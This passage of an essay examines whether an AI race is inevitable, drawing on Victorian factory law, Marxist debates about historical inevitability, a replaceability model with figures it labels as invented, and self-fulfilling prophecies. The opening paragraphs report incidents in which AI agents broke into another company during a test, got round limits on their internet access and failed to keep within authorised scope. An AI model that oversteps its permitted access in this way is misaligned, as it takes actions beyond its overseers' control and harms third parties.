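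In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access. OpenAI promised to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept within its authorised scope.

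OpenAI's rivals did not wait for it. Anthropic launched a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September. If competition always prevented leading developers from holding back, OpenAI would have carried on, so the strongest version of the race argument is wrong about this case. Weaker versions are still consistent with it, because OpenAI stopped after its systems had done things that everyone could see, and an agent that exceeds its instructions is a poor product and a legal risk. These pauses are much weaker evidence that a company would stop for a danger that had not yet appeared. It is also too early to know what OpenAI lost by pausing.

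In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but left the slower pace for companies to agree on together. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Three days before the essay, OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules.

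Like the potters, the two companies were willing to take a fairly cheap precaution alone but wanted the expensive one to apply to everybody. Marvel's argument is a reason to ask who else would bear the cost. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can easily pay for a team of evaluators, while a small developer might have to delay a product to do so. The details of a proposed rule are better evidence of a company's aims than its speeches. For example, a rule that would have stopped the company's own last release is hard to explain as an attack on competitors.

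Voluntary coordination has the same weakness as in Blackburn, because a company that keeps investing while others slow down can gain on them. Not everyone wanted to join. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Competition law is another obstacle because courts tend to be suspicious of rivals who agree to produce less. A government could remove that obstacle by setting the limit itself.

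On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House to police themselves, the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court, so it has less legal force than the 1802 Factory Act. Signing required little of the companies, so it is weak evidence either that competition compels them or that they can resist it. If companies choose friendly auditors, the audits could be as partial as Eskrigge's court, where a bench made up mostly of cotton spinners acquitted another cotton spinner.

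Even a weak law can make it easier to argue for a stronger one. *Origins of the Factory Acts* argues that the 1802 Act was important because it let later campaigners say that Parliament had already accepted responsibility for factory conditions and only had to decide how far to regulate them. Similarly, a company that has agreed to outside audits will find it harder to claim that they are impractical. But paid inspectors came 31 years after the 1802 Act, and few people who worry about AI think they have that long.

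### One parliament and many states

Parliament could bind every cotton mill in the United Kingdom, but no government can bind every leading AI developer, because they are divided mainly between the United States and China. Victorian mill owners made a similar point about foreign competition, telling inspectors that shifting hours were "the only possible plan" for keeping Britain's industrial supremacy. They were wrong, at least at the time. In 1855 a factory inspector reported that Prussian workers worked at least ten hours a week more than English ones, and Britain still led the world in cotton. A country with a large lead can evidently accept some restraint, but one with a lead of only a few months has less room to do so, and its government may be less willing to take the risk.

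An unsafe AI system might also hurt people everywhere, no matter where it was built. A Prussian mill that overworked its children did not injure any in Lancashire, so an English law could protect English children completely. A national AI law would remove only the danger from that country's own developers. A US law could still remove a large part of the danger, since several of the most capable developers are American.

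Other countries eventually followed Britain, as the preface to *A History of Factory Legislation* describes, but slowly and unevenly. France passed a law on child labour in 1841 but hardly enforced it. Marx quotes a Belgian minister who had meant to propose a law in each of three years but had always met too much opposition.

Governments did better with white phosphorus matches, which could give the workers who made them a disease that destroyed the jawbone. Finland and Denmark banned the material on their own in the 1870s, but larger producers held back, partly for fear of losing exports. In 1906 several European states agreed at Berne to ban it together, and Britain, which had stayed out at first, passed its own ban two years later. By then manufacturers had a safer substitute, and an official could test a match for white phosphorus.

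AI has no comparable substitute, and the two main rivals, the United States and China, have only begun to talk. In September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A treaty to limit the race would need something as easy to check as a railway clock or a match head. Large data centres are hard to hide, so governments might be able to count a developer's chips and measure its electricity use. They would then know roughly how much computing power the developer had, but not how carefully it had tested its AI systems.

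## If it will happen anyway, does one developer's choice matter?

Without an enforceable law or treaty, each developer must decide alone whether its restraint would achieve anything. If somebody is certain to build the dangerous system, holding back can look pointless. Marxists faced a similar problem, except that they wanted the inevitable event to happen. The *Communist Manifesto* (1848) calls the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat "equally inevitable", yet it ends by urging workers to unite. The German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler thought this was contradictory, arguing that nobody founds a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon.

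### Working for the inevitable

The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov, in *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898), called it absurd to compare a revolution to an eclipse, because people help to cause revolutions but not eclipses. He supposed that an event requires a set of conditions, *S*, which includes the work of one capable supporter, *a*. If the supporter hears that the event is certain and goes to sleep, only *S* − *a* remains. The event still happens on time if someone equally capable takes over. Otherwise it may happen later, less fully or not at all.

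In a footnote to his book on Marx, quoted in Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen*, G. A. Cohen wrote that if the socialist revolution is inevitable, it is so "because of what men, being rational, are bound to do". He returned to the question in a 1986 essay, "Historical Inevitability and Human Agency in Marxism". On this view, an outcome can be certain and still depend on people's choices. A strong army may be sure to beat a weak one, but only because its soldiers will fight. If they all went home because victory was certain, they would lose.

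That explains why the soldiers have to fight as a group, but it gives any one soldier much less reason to fight. The more certain the victory, the more soldiers the army can spare. If a strike needs 10,000 workers to succeed and 50,000 are expected to join, any one of them can stay at work without endangering the strike. This is the free-rider problem, which Elster raised about trade unions. If workers rationally pursue only their own interests, Cohen's reason for expecting the revolution is also a reason to doubt it.

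According to *G. A. Cohen's Vision of Socialism*, Cohen thought one person's contribution made little or no difference to the outcome of a political struggle, and that Marxists joined anyway because they believed capitalism was unjust. Another possible reason is to bring the outcome about sooner. An editorial in Socialist Studies' *A Special Issue on G.A. Cohen* (2012) reports his observation that Marx and Rosa Luxemburg made great sacrifices, ostensibly for this purpose, although they considered victory certain. Marx wrote in the preface to *Capital* that a society cannot skip stages of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs".

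Cohen's account of inevitability fits the AI race better than it fits the revolution. Levine's *against inevitability* lists the *Manifesto* alongside Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" (1968), in which herders acting rationally, from self-interest alone, keep adding animals to a shared pasture until they ruin it. Developers in a race are in a similar position, because each would like to leave restraint to the others. The free-rider problem therefore makes the race more likely, whereas it makes the revolution less likely. But Hardin thought herders could prevent the ruin by agreeing to impose rules on one another, so it is inevitable only while the pasture stays open to everyone.

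### Four questions about replaceability

Replaceability is the claim that one developer's restraint changes little because another developer will do the work instead. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is an example of someone who held back. He joined the American atomic bomb project because he feared Germany would build a bomb first, and he left at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up. The Americans tested a bomb about seven months later, and there is no sign that his departure delayed it.

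"If we don't build it, someone else will" is a claim about whether a technology will be built. People often treat the claim as if it also settled when the technology will be built, in what form, and who is responsible.

Suppose each of five developers, working separately, has a 10 percent chance each year of building a certain system. The chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is 99.5 percent. If one developer drops out, the chance is still 98.5 percent, so the dropout hardly affects whether the system gets built. But the average wait for the first success rises from about 2.4 years to 2.9, a delay of nearly six months.

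How replaceable a developer is depends on what it builds. A reader of the political theorist Jodi Dean's essay *The inevitability fetish* objected that one person had created OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular in early 2026. Many programmers could have built such an agent, but it relied on models that only a few companies could afford to train. Drago points out that Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars, and raised the offer by half when he refused. Companies wouldn't bid that much for people they could easily replace. But the high price also suggests that several companies expect to reach the same goal and are bidding for a few months' advantage.

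Drago also argues that individual decisions brought today's AI forward by decades. Google published the research behind the transformer, the design modern language models rely on, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI started with donors who expected no return, and it released ChatGPT although, he says, most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. "Decades" is probably an overestimate, because other researchers had published attention, the transformer's central technique, in 2014. A few years is more plausible, and that would still have made a large difference to anyone trying to make the systems safe.

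One developer can also influence the form AI development takes. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 linking its safeguards to the abilities of its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic may not deserve all the credit. When it weakened its policy in 2026, it may have made it easier for other developers to weaken theirs.

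Drago calls the belief that technology is beyond human control "technocalvinism", and he complains that it leaves people blameless for what they build. Replaceability cannot excuse a developer that easily. A court would not acquit a hired killer because his client had a second killer ready. If replaceability were enough of an excuse, each of five developers could point to the other four, and nobody would be responsible for a disaster all five had worked towards.

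The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a harder case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can get a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. Williams thought that George was specially responsible for what he did himself, and that a theory based only on results would leave this out. But results matter too, so a developer in George's position needs some way to estimate them.

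### One of five developers abstains

Suppose five developers could release equally powerful systems after 12, 15, 18, 24 and 30 months. If only the leader abstains, the first release comes three months later, but if only one of the others abstains, its date doesn't change.

Suppose that a system released in month 12 with ordinary care has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and that safety research available to everyone reduces this by one percentage point a month. The second developer's system, released in month 15, would have a 17 percent chance. Suppose also that the leader could halve its own system's risk by testing it unusually well, without taking longer. The table gives the total chance of a disaster under these assumptions. All the figures are invented.

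| | Only the first system released is dangerous | All the systems released are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The leader abstains | 17% | 36% |
| The leader releases a system built with ordinary care | 20% | 49% |
| The leader releases an unusually well-tested system | 10% | 42% |

A leader that is no more careful than its rivals reduces the danger by abstaining. If the leader is much more careful and only the first system matters, abstaining raises the risk from 10 percent to 17 percent, because a less careful rival takes the lead. The first system might be the only one that matters if it gave its owner the power to stop the others. The benefit of the delay could still outweigh the loss of the leader's care, but only if the second developer were more than ten months behind.

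When every system is dangerous, even the careful leader does better to abstain, because its rivals release their systems anyway and its own only adds to the danger. People who say "better us than them" tend to overlook this. The leader could still justify taking part if that made its rivals safer, such as by giving them better tests or persuading a government to require them. In this example, it would have to reduce the four rivals' combined risk from 36 percent to about 28 percent. A company that defends its place in the race this way should be able to show what its rivals do differently because of it.

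The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. If safety researchers can learn little until they have a more powerful system to study, the three months achieve almost nothing. The delay could also be shorter if the leader's engineers went to work for the second developer, which might then finish in month 13. Or it could be longer, because a rival that no longer fears the leader may spend more time on testing.

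The leader could also finish its system and hold it back for testing until its rival is nearly ready. In month 15 a well-tested system would have a risk of 8.5 percent, the lowest available when only the first system matters. But the leader would need to know how close its rival was, keep its system from leaking or being stolen, and resist using its lead for something else.

### From "inevitable" to "hasten it"

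Barnett and colleagues move quickly from the claim that full automation is inevitable to the advice that people should speed it up. They write that the only real choice is "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. But they concede that people may also try to slow it down. If engineers who join them can bring the date forward, engineers who refuse and governments that impose rules can presumably push it back.

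The advice therefore needs other premises. One is that full automation is good, which Barnett and colleagues defend separately. Another is that it is better sooner than later, which doesn't follow from its being good, because it may be better still after people have prepared for it. They also have to assume that extra speed won't make the form of the technology worse, and that the people they recruit are not so replaceable that joining makes no difference. With these premises, the argument no longer needs the claim of inevitability, because anyone who accepted them would have a reason to speed up automation even if it were only possible. Someone who thought automation inevitable but harmful would have a reason to delay it, as people do with death. Dean makes a similar point about death, noting that "you can't stop it", "you should not stop it" and "you should make it as fast as you can" are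 different claims.

Barnett and colleagues' strongest reason for moving quickly is that it could bring cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people now alive. About 60 million of the world's just over 8 billion people die each year. On the very generous assumption that full automation would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would mean the deaths of about 0.75% of the people alive today. The delay would save more of these lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If automation prevented only some deaths, or took years to do so, a smaller reduction would be enough. The disagreement is then over whether a delay would reduce the risk at all, and the claim that automation is inevitable is irrelevant to that question.

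Drago accuses Barnett and colleagues of inconsistency for recruiting people to a cause whose success they call certain. Drago makes the same charge against Marx and against John Calvin, who preached although he thought God had already decided whom to save. Plekhanov's arithmetic answers this charge. Calvin held that God uses preaching to reach the people he has chosen, and Marx expected workers to make the revolution. An employer who wants an inevitable technology sooner can consistently advertise for engineers. The employer would be inconsistent only if he also told the engineers that their choices make no difference.

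### When belief in a race helps to cause it

In 1948 Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank cannot pay its depositors. They hurry to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. He thought the same could happen between two countries that believe war is inevitable. Each answers the other's defensive preparations with more of its own, until their expectation of war helps cause one. Plekhanov had noticed something similar fifty years earlier. When opponents of a change decide that it is inevitable, some stop resisting, which makes the change more likely, while others resist harder out of despair.

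Dean thinks talk of inevitability makes advanced AI more likely by attracting investment. In her account, technology leaders need enormous sums for data, computing power and energy, and investors supply the money because they believe advanced AI is certain to arrive. This is plausible for companies that depend on outside funding, but less so for Google and Meta, which can spend their own profits. She adds that when the people building AI call it inevitable, they are saying that they can build it and will. If so, they are partly stating their intentions, which others can ask them to change.

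In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race between countries could make governments feel insecure and less willing to cooperate, even if nobody was racing yet. If this started a real race, developers could neglect safety and the winner could gain too much power. They suggested describing AI as a shared undertaking instead.

Race arguments are common in American politics, and officials use them against caution, but they don't always persuade legislators. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and that July the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. Yet in the same month the Senate voted 99 to 1 against restricting the states' power to regulate AI, though supporters of the restriction had argued that state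 rules would help China. These episodes can't show whether any company tested its models less because of race arguments.

Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy applies only if the belief was originally false. If two countries would have raced anyway, their leaders were right to expect it. Belief also matters more in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma. During the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By late 1961 satellite photographs had convinced American intelligence that the Soviets had very few. The United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built up a larger force. The false belief helped to start the build-up, but something else must have kept it going.

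A prediction can also fail because people learn of it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1963), in *Prediction and Politics*, gave the example of British smallholders between the wars. When few people kept pigs, prices were high and feed was cheap, so many farmers started breeding them at once. The price fell, many gave up, and the cycle began again. An economist could predict the cycle only until the farmers noticed it. MacIntyre thought capitalists had escaped their own cycle of slumps by learning about it, and he wrote that there were "no longer slumps". The recessions of the 1970s and of 2008 suggest he was too hopeful.

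A developer that understands an AI race also has less incentive to go against the trend than a farmer who understands the pig cycle. The farmer can profit by breeding pigs when others give up, and if enough farmers do this, the cycle flattens out. A developer gets no such reward for slowing down while its rivals speed up. Warnings about the race can still prevent what they predict, but mostly by persuading governments to act, and governments have little reason to try if they are told the race is unstoppable.

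Denying a real race can also do harm. A government that thinks its rivals are holding back may neglect to protect its laboratories from theft or to prepare for what a rival might release. It will also see no need for a treaty, since countries negotiate arms limits because they admit they are competing. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American restraint did not lead to defeat, because the United States still had nuclear weapons, but it did not end the competition. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme only in 1992, so anyone who declared the race over when the treaty was signed was wrong for about twenty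 years.
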